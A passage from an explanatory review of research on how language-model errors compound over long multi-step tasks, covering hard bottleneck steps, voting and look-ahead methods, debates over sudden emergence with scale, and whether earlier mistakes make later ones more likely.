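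| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate goes from 20% to 100%, then to 0%, 96% and 0% as the puzzle grows. A fixed accuracy per step can't produce this pattern, because the success rate would then always fall as the task got longer. Each puzzle size contains different board positions, and success depends on whether the model consistently gets any of them wrong.

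The effect of voting is also evidence of hard steps. At size 11, o4-mini succeeds 14% of the time with one answer per move. If all 143 moves were equally hard, each would have an accuracy of 0.986, and voting would raise the success rate above 99.9%. Voting actually raises it only to 76%. A single step with an accuracy of about 0.6 could explain the difference.

On these steps, the models usually chose the right move but made a mistake writing out the new board, typically by dropping or adding a piece in a long row of identical letters. When o4-mini was given the move and only had to carry it out, it did little better than when it also had to choose the move. In the Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would remove many of the errors, but they did not test this. If they are right, the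 bottleneck is due as much to the notation as to the puzzle.

The hard steps also differed from model to model. At size 13, Pushkin and Abbé found that the distribution of errors over the moves differed much more between models than between repeated samples from one model. This suggests that a vote among several models could get past steps where one of them would fail alone. They did not try this either, and it would help only at steps where more models choose the right move than any one wrong move.

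### Looking ahead

LEAD first samples several independent answers to the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it has the model generate the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, counts each remaining sequence's move for the current step as a vote, and continues until one move leads by three votes.

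This works because the difficulty of a step depends on where the model starts. GPT-5.2's hardest step at size 15 was step 63. It got that step right 50% of the time when a call began there, 74% when the call began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two steps earlier. Planning eight moves ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy steps but raised it on the hardest ones, which is worthwhile when the hardest steps determine whether the task succeeds.

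Pushkin and Abbé also removed the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of LEAD | o4-mini, size 13 | GPT-5.2, size 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76% | 100% |
| Without planning beyond the current step | 28% | 32% |
| Without discarding contradictory sequences | 52% | 80% |
| Without the earlier starting position | 0% | 60% |

For o4-mini, the second starting position mattered most. For GPT-5.2, the loss was greater without the look-ahead, but a third starting position restored success to 100%.

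The method still fails if the model is consistently wrong, since unanimous wrong answers never trigger the look-ahead. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 answers will all agree on it 42% of the time, but 70 answers only 3%. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial answers to 70 for the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and the success rates of 80% and 60% come from this modified version. The method also uses far more tokens. At size 17, GPT-5.2 used about 44 million per attempt, compared with 2 million for plain voting.

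Voting also helps only with the steps it is applied to. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a short code through 64 rounds of arithmetic. One copy of the model directed the work over 196 calls and carried four large numbers from each call to the next. In the most demanding version, other copies did the arithmetic, with a majority vote of three on every operation. Voting removed nearly all the random arithmetic errors. Most of the remaining failures came from the directing copy, whose actions were not put to a vote. In seven long runs it skipped from round 39 to round 48, which it never did in a successful run. Because the error recurred at the same place, this may be a hard step, though seven runs are a small sample.

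### The claim that only 5–10% of tokens matter

Hard steps also appear in a popular reply to LeCun's argument about long texts. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that a small group of *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical connectives, decides whether a text is correct, while the rest follow almost automatically. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

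where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and other tokens. They estimate that 5–10% of tokens are key tokens. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than the text, perhaps with its square root or logarithm, or stops growing altogether, as in the last three rows of the table of growth rates above. Success would then fall much more slowly than under exponential decay, or stop falling.

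The formula's arithmetic is correct if errors are independent, but the estimate that 5–10% of tokens are key doesn't support the slow decline. If key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, their number grows in proportion to the text's length, and the decay is still exponential. With a share of 9%, an e_key of 1% and no other errors, the length at 50% success rises from 69 tokens to about 770. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share k/n as "small and stable" in one place and k as growing more slowly than n in others, but these can't both hold over a wide range of lengths.

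The evidence comes from studies that measured other things. The 9% figure goes back to *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over all its tokens. Fang and colleagues investigated why it predicts so poorly how well models use long documents. For each token in a collection of government reports, they compared the probability a model gave it after reading all the preceding text with the probability after reading only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. For fewer than 10% of tokens, the longer text raised the logarithm of the probability by more than 2, making the token at least seven times as likely. Perplexity computed on a selection of such tokens correlated at −0.96 with the models' scores on a long-document test, while ordinary perplexity barely correlated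 with them.

This shows which tokens depend on distant text, but not which mistakes would ruin an answer. A wrong digit in a calculation can ruin the answer even if everything needed to get it right is in the line above. Fang and colleagues also deliberately left out tokens that remained hard to predict with the full text. A model is most likely to go wrong on those tokens, so the selection excludes many of the most likely bottlenecks.

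The 9% share also depends on the cut-off. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted every token that became easier to predict when the context doubled in length, and found that more than 40% did in almost all settings. The two results are compatible because many tokens can benefit a little while few benefit a lot.

The measure also doesn't carry over well to reasoning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out a solution and found a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity but only 0.60 to 0.62 for Fang and colleagues' version. The solutions were short, so they gave a measure designed for long documents little text to use. Arbuzov and colleagues nevertheless apply the measure to errors of every kind, including those in short calculations.

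A more general part of their argument, that an average over all tokens can hide the one that matters, has better support. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can make a confident mistake while its average error over the whole text gets arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also finds that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, so the mixture of important and unimportant tokens isn't the whole explanation.

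Arbuzov and colleagues' other sources have similar gaps. One group of researchers changed a text classifier's decision by altering 5–10% of the input words, and another compressed a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. Both results concern a model's input, whereas k counts decisions in its output. For success to stop falling with length, e_non would also have to shrink faster than 1/n, since even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce success to 37% at 100,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non on the same benchmark, and that they have not fitted their curves to data.

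### Looking for decisive tokens directly

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what the argument needs. They took 1,610 mathematics solutions written by seven small open models. From each token, they had the model finish the solution 64 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A *cliff token* is one at which this success rate drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for chance, or at least 18 points in all. In one solution, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there were wrong.

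They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 solutions, an average of about two per solution that had any. At a share of 5%, even a 200-token solution would have ten. So the tokens that can sharply change the outcome seem much rarer than Arbuzov and colleagues' key tokens, at least in short mathematical texts.

Some of the 709 cliff tokens must be noise. Ko and colleagues label a cliff token "deterministic" if the model chose it with more than 99% probability. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each token the model might choose, weighted by the probability of choosing it. A choice that is 99% certain can therefore lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, not 18. About 200 of the detections are deterministic, going by the shares reported for each model, and they probably reflect random variation between two sets of 64 samples. When Ko and colleagues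 raised the basic threshold from 10 to 20 points, only 202 cliff tokens remained.

A separate experiment with new samples confirms that many of the others are real. Ko and colleagues restarted failed solutions just before or just after the first cliff token. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time when restarted before the token and 23% when restarted after it. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were close, at 38% and 36%, but they were based on four solutions. Of the 358 solutions that contained a cliff token, 32% still ended with the right answer, often because the model corrected its mistake.

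Cliff tokens do not explain most of the failures in this study. Ko and colleagues report how often restarting before the first cliff token succeeds, first averaged over the failed solutions that contain one, then over all failed solutions, with those lacking one counted as zero. The ratio of the two averages implies that about half of the failed solutions to grade-school problems contained a cliff token, compared with about 40% on a harder set and only about 6% on AIME, a difficult competition for school students. In some of the remaining solutions, the chance of success may have fallen gradually, in drops too small to count as cliffs. Others never had much chance, including all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's failures on AIME, where the chance of success stayed below 5% throughout.

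## Does a weakest step make an ability appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted from the small models' results. Multi-step tasks are a standard example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists multi-step reasoning among the emergent abilities, but notes that the suddenness is in dispute. The way steps combine could explain a sudden rise in success if the model learns the weak step abruptly. Otherwise, neither multiplying the accuracies of many steps nor having one weak step limit the whole task makes success rise much more steeply with model size.

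### How steep can the scale curve be?

The derivation needs a single measure of capability, x. This is a simplification, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives it some support, since one general dimension dominates the scores on the 39 benchmarks it combines. Assume that each extra unit of x multiplies the odds of getting any given step right by the same factor, eᵃ. The accuracy of step i is then a logistic (S-shaped) function,

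pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − dᵢ))),

where the difficulty dᵢ is the capability at which the model gets the step right half the time. Assume also that the task needs every step, that errors are independent at any given capability, and that the model repairs nothing. Success, S, is then p₁p₂…pₙ.

The accuracy of step i grows at the rate a × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is a(1 − pᵢ) as a proportion of its current value. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

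dS/dx = S × a × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

The sum in brackets is the average number of errors per run if the model attempts every step. At S = 0.5, the slope is therefore 0.5a times that average. We still need to find what values the average can take when half of all runs contain no errors.

At 50% success, the average number of errors per run is at least 0.5, because half the runs fail and each failed run contains at least one error. It is at most ln 2, about 0.69, because 1 − p never exceeds −ln(p), where p is a step's success probability, and the values of −ln(p) across the steps add up to −ln(0.5). The slope at 50% success therefore lies between 0.25a and 0.35a, whatever the number of steps and the mix of difficulties. The upper limit applies when there are many equally hard steps. The lower limit applies when a single hard step causes all the errors, so a bottleneck produces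 the flattest curve that these assumptions allow.

Compounding mainly moves the threshold. With n steps of equal difficulty d, success reaches 50% at a capability of about d + ln(n/ln 2)/a:

| Number of equal steps | Capability needed for 50% success, above d | Slope at 50% success | Gain in capability from 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25a | 4.4/a |
| 10 | 2.6/a | 0.33a | 3.2/a |
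| 100 | 5.0/a | 0.35a | 3.1/a |
| 1,000 | 7.3/a | 0.35a | 3.1/a |

Suppose each new generation of models doubles the odds of getting a step right. The success rate on a single step then takes 6.3 generations to rise from 10% to 90%, while the success rate on a task of 100 equally hard steps takes 4.5. A task of 1,000 such steps also takes about 4.5 generations, but the rise happens 3.3 generations later than for the 100-step task.

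One step among 100 determines the threshold only if it is much harder than the rest. If the other 99 are all as hard as each other and the hard step's difficulty exceeds theirs by 5/a, or about seven generations in the example, those 99 steps still cause half the errors at the 50% point.

### What a different axis or a steeper step changes

These results follow from the assumptions and are not measurements. How sudden the rise looks depends heavily on the chart's horizontal axis. If the chart plots success against step accuracy, the slope at 50% success is about n/2, where n is the number of steps. A 100-step task then goes from 10% to 90% success as step accuracy rises from 0.977 to 0.999, which looks like a sudden jump. The same models plotted by generation would show a rise spread over 4.5 generations.

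The other important assumption is that all steps have the same slope. If their slopes differ, each one affects the task's slope in proportion to that step's share of the errors. Near the threshold of a task with a bottleneck, almost all errors come from the hard step, so the task's curve takes on that step's slope. If the hard step's slope is 10a, the task's slope at 50% success is 2.5a. A steep slope on an easy step has no effect, because the model already gets that step right. The task therefore has a sharp threshold only if the model learns the hard step abruptly, and slow improvement on that step flattens the curve.

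A steep fall in success as a task gets longer is different from a sudden gain in ability as models grow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) compares the drop in success as a prompt gains constraints to emergence with scale. But it finds that each extra constraint multiplies the success rate by about 0.92, which is close to the gradual exponential decay of the independent-step model.

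### Progress hidden behind a bottleneck

A bottleneck can make an ability seem to appear suddenly even if the model improves gradually at the bottleneck step. Suppose a model gets the hard step right 1% of the time and all the other steps right 10% of the time, so it completes 0.1% of tasks. If training raises the other steps to 90%, the model still completes only 0.9% of tasks, or about one in a test of 100. If the hard step then improves to 90%, the model completes 81% of tasks. Without the earlier progress on the other steps, it would complete only 9%.

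The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of dependence in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product needs n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. If mistakes are independent, expected output is proportional to q₁q₂…qₙ. The gain from a more skilled worker is then proportional to all the other workers' skills multiplied together. Firms with good workers in every other task therefore bid the most for a good worker in the last one, and people of similar skill end up working together.

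Small differences in skill also produce large differences in output. With 50 tasks and the same capital, workers with a skill of 0.99 produce about eight times as much as workers with a skill of 0.95.

In the O-ring function, raising any worker's skill by 1% raises output by 1%, whether that worker is the best or the worst, so despite its name it is not a strict weakest-link rule. The weakest worker matters more because they have more room to improve. Raising a worker's skill from 0.5 to a perfect 1 doubles output, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%. Kremer also assumes that several poor workers can't replace a good one. Similarly, on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, extra votes didn't help when most of the answers were wrong.

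Language models show a similar pattern when a task combines two abilities. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to score 17 models on single abilities, such as reasoning or image recognition, and on tasks that required two of them. In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two single abilities differed by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale. Its score on the combined task was lower than both in 38 of these cases, and between the two but closer to the lower one in the other 20.

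They then wrote prompts to strengthen one ability at a time. Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition, its weaker ability, rose from 51 to 55, and its score on tasks combining images and reasoning rose from 50 to 54. Gemini 1.5 Flash fits the pattern less well. Its image recognition rose from 57 to 63, but its combined score didn't change, possibly because its reasoning fell from 63 to 60. The scores are ratings of quality, not success rates, so we can't use them to test whether the accuracies multiply.

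*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a bottleneck that disappeared during training. The researchers trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on simple pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained four of the eight combinations. By about the 4th pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it stayed biased towards red, the more common colour, until about the 10th. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly began to produce small blue triangles, which differ from every training picture in at least two properties.

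Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right. This score jumped late in training, while an additive score rose smoothly. The model didn't learn to change colours reliably until the final stage, so its earlier progress on shape and size barely affected the product.

Their mathematical model gives less support to the idea that combining more abilities makes learning more abrupt. It assumes that a network has the same chance, p, of learning each ability at each time step and never forgets one. The chance of having learned all n abilities by time t is then (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 1%, the chance of having learned a single ability rises from 10% to 90% between steps 10 and 229. For 100 abilities, the same rise happens between steps 376 and 682, so it starts much later and takes longer. The curve for 100 abilities looks sharper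 only on a logarithmic time axis, which shows ratios, because 682 is less than twice 376 while 229 is more than 20 times 10.

If a combined task needs all its components, a model can't reach a given accuracy on it before reaching that accuracy on each component. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this on 91 small tasks at successive stages of training in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combined task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the right verb form and capital letters. The combined task emerged no earlier than either component in 54 of 76 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in three.

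An exception means either that the model didn't need the component as the separate test measured it, or that measurement noise reversed the order. Liu and colleagues also predicted progress on a combined task much better when they used other combined tasks as well as simple ones. Using only simple tasks increased the average error by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Combining skills may therefore be a difficult step in itself, which tests of the separate skills would miss.

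### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

The best-known challenge to sudden emergence is that scoring methods create it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, assume that a model's loss per token (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right token) falls as a power of its number of parameters, N. If tokens are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability

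exp(−L × (c/N)ᵇ),

where b and c are positive constants. They argue that requiring every token to be right makes smooth progress look sudden, especially when answers are long.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It used four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers seemed to jump with model size. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would need correcting, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

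Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Two scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This count alone is weak evidence that the scoring methods cause the jumps, because popular methods will produce more claims of every kind. Google's LaMDA models provide stronger evidence, since they no longer showed jumps on the same tasks when scored by the probabilities they gave to the options.

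But in their formula, longer answers shift the curve to the right without making it steeper on the logarithmic size axis that they use. Multiplying L by five, for example, has the same effect as multiplying c by 5^(1/b). For an answer of any length, going from 10% to 90% success requires a 22-fold fall in the loss per token. Longer answers push the rise towards larger models, where there were fewer measurements. None of the four models they tested had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any rise in that range would look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues name sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent emergence.

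The 22-fold fall also needs an explanation. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the average loss of the Pythia models, an open family of language models, falls by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a 22-fold fall would take about 16 tenfold increases. The comparison is rough, partly because average loss includes many tokens that no model could predict with certainty. Still, if arithmetic improves from 10% to 90% over one or two tenfold increases, the loss on those digits must fall far faster than the average, and the scoring method can't explain that difference.

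The choice of metric explains some apparent jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the average training loss had fallen below a certain level. This was true for accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, which measures squared error in those probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain.

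### Steps that models learn abruptly

Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn many skills in indivisible units, which they call *quanta*. To illustrate this, they trained small networks on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power of network size.

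In about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They interpret this as many skills each contributing a little, unlike in a task that fails if any skill is missing.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models for the cause of abrupt learning. It compares ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in their *random seed*, which sets the starting values of the network. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier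 on average, but the timing varied from run to run. The probability a model gave to the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions.

The jump coincided with changes in *attention*, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. This task required one part of the model to attend to the previous token and another to find what to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns of 16 such parts into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. They had chosen those parts because each had a large effect on the same example, which favoured a positive result. The test is still direct evidence that a bottleneck can disappear abruptly, although the models were small and the tasks much simpler than an agent's.

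Gradual progress can lead up to such a jump. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that slowly learn useful internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. A fixed rule for choosing answers can also turn gradual progress into a jump. A model that always gives its most probable answer switches from wrong to right as soon as the right answer becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this effect, in which success appears suddenly when a smoothly rising score crosses a threshold.

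### One training run or many

Most published scale curves include only one training run at each size, so a jump may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size, changing only the random seed between them, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.

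As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. A curve with only one run at each size could therefore look smooth or abrupt, depending on the random seeds. For example, if the chance of learning a skill rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five sizes, a series with one model at each size may well show two failures followed by three successes.

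Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by its largest loss on any single token, which measures the weakest step on a continuous scale. The split is therefore not simply a result of requiring every digit to be right. No network succeeded below a minimum size, and the successful group appeared suddenly at three layers when they varied depth, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger still, so one series of models can jump at a size larger than the smallest that can learn the skill.

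### Why benchmark scores can still rise smoothly

A benchmark score averages many tasks, so sudden gains on individual tasks can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose each of 100 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% success at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly over ten generations of models. The benchmark score then rises by ten points per generation. That slope depends on how far apart the thresholds are, not on how abruptly each task becomes solvable.

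Average training loss can hide sudden changes in the same way. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed together. They found frequent breakthroughs in particular skills, such as parts of arithmetic, that did not show clearly in the overall loss curve.

If all the tasks in a benchmark share a bottleneck, averaging their scores doesn't smooth out the jump, and the whole benchmark can jump. In multiple-choice tests, the answer format is a shared bottleneck, because a model that doesn't reply in the required form gets no credit for what it knows. To study this, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and retrained it with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some of the resulting models scored near zero because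 they hadn't learned the format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. On the same mixture, the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or higher.

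## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

When researchers plant errors in a language model's context, the model often makes more errors of its own. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* when the errors appear in the model's own earlier answers. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. The size of the effect varies widely between models and tasks. The harm to a long task depends on whether the model can repair its mistakes.

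### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

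All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of 0.99 would have kept that share above half for 68 turns. Halving in 15 turns requires survival factors that average about 0.955. When the models only had to look up values, or only had to add pairs of numbers, they were almost perfect for long stretches, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping track of the total.

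Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues score each turn against the model's own previous total, so a slip counts as one error even if it makes every later total wrong. The decline therefore means the models made new mistakes more often.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so length had some effect. It fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors. Because the researchers set the error rate, a shared cause such as an unusually hard run can't explain this further drop. The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline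 in ordinary runs comes from self-conditioning, because that share also depends on how many errors those runs contain.

Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. Given an error-free history, the largest ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so scale alone did not remove self-conditioning.

Deleting old turns from the context helped. This is possible in this task because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. Asking the models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 with reasoning enabled barely improved, sometimes making arithmetic errors during the check.

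Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in an online shop and 20% on a set of research questions. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may have misunderstood something at the start.

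### Does reasoning first remove the effect?

In the running-sum task, one mistake made the next more likely for some models, but not for Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. These models were as accurate at turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it contained only correct ones, and their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that they may benefit from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context. Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason, with their earlier reasoning left in the context, still made more errors after a faulty history.

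Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and measured the largest number of words they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models managed more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. In the independent-step model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's to about one in 1,900. These results are from 2025, and the models are no longer the latest. The test also scored only the final sum, so a model could make an error and correct it along the way.

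Later work shows that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
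|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

Across four such competitions, one wrong draft changed GPT-5's accuracy by +1 to −6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −4. Most open models lost much more, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, these models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one.

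In the running-sum experiment, the errors are answers from earlier turns, and a model can work out the new total without them. In the other experiment, the error is a wrong draft of the same problem the model is trying to solve, which may make it harder to ignore. Agents face both situations because they move on to new steps but also retry failed ones. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

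*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without wrong answers in earlier turns. GPT-4.1's accuracy without the wrong answers barely predicted which puzzles it would solve with them (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Being reliable on a puzzle therefore protected some models more than others, though these correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

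### How much harm do failed actions do?

In ordinary agent runs, tasks with errors are less likely to be completed. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B completed 40% of its ALFWorld tasks when it made no invalid action and 8% when it made at least one. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81% and 33%. Differences in task difficulty could explain much of these gaps, because harder tasks cause more errors and are also less likely to be completed.

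To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions, along with the resulting error messages, into the history. These actions left the household unchanged, and the agent kept the same number of actions to finish the task. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way through a run:

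| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra harm from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |

Insertions at the halfway point did 2.0 to 3.0 points of extra harm. The effect is real but small compared with the gaps of 32 and 47 points in ordinary runs. With three insertions, most of the loss came from the extra text, and the extra harm did not clearly grow with the number of failures. The experiment measures only the influence of the text, but in an ordinary run a mistake can also waste actions or leave objects in the wrong place.

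*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a task in which earlier mistakes cannot change the right answers to later steps. The model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. The researchers corrupted or corrected letters the model had already written, then had it write the next one. Corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Correct earlier steps can still help. For example, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in Checkers Jumping right more often when it started one or two moves earlier.

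The share of errors in the whole answer had about twice as much influence as the share in the last ten letters, so a short run of correct steps may not be enough to undo the effect of earlier mistakes. Greater length also lowered the estimated probability of a correct letter by 0.43, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters. This estimate is less secure because Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally. They also score letters by position, so if a model skips one letter, many later ones count as wrong even if it translates them properly. In unaltered outputs, a single omission can look like a long series of new errors.

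### Old errors and new ones

A similar problem arises when a model carries a value from step to step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one. The model never miscounted in 20 runs of 400 steps each. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 altered runs, the model kept counting up by one from the wrong number, so every later number was wrong even though the model made no new mistake. When each message included a reminder of the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

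If a researcher marks each number in such a run against the correct list, one error seems to make all later errors certain. This may be the right way to measure success, because the final count is wrong. But to find out whether mistakes cause new mistakes, the researcher has to mark only whether the model added one at each step, and by that measure the run shows no self-conditioning.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of tool calls. In chains of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B made 57% of its calls correctly when given a correct history, but only 18% when it had to build on its own results. Across all models, none of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the reference solution. A match was almost impossible because each tool transformed numbers by a hidden formula, so a model that had made an error couldn't work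 out the reference values.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls using the values the model actually had. Errors in the context lowered accuracy by 15% for one small model and 32% for another, relative to each model's accuracy in a clean context. The uncertainty is large, with intervals of 2–27% and 7–50%. Because the models made these errors themselves, the contexts with errors may have come from harder tasks, which would explain part of the difference. The original scoring rule had also made it impossible to observe repair, since a model that often recovered would score the same as one that never did.

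### The natural experiment on tool calls

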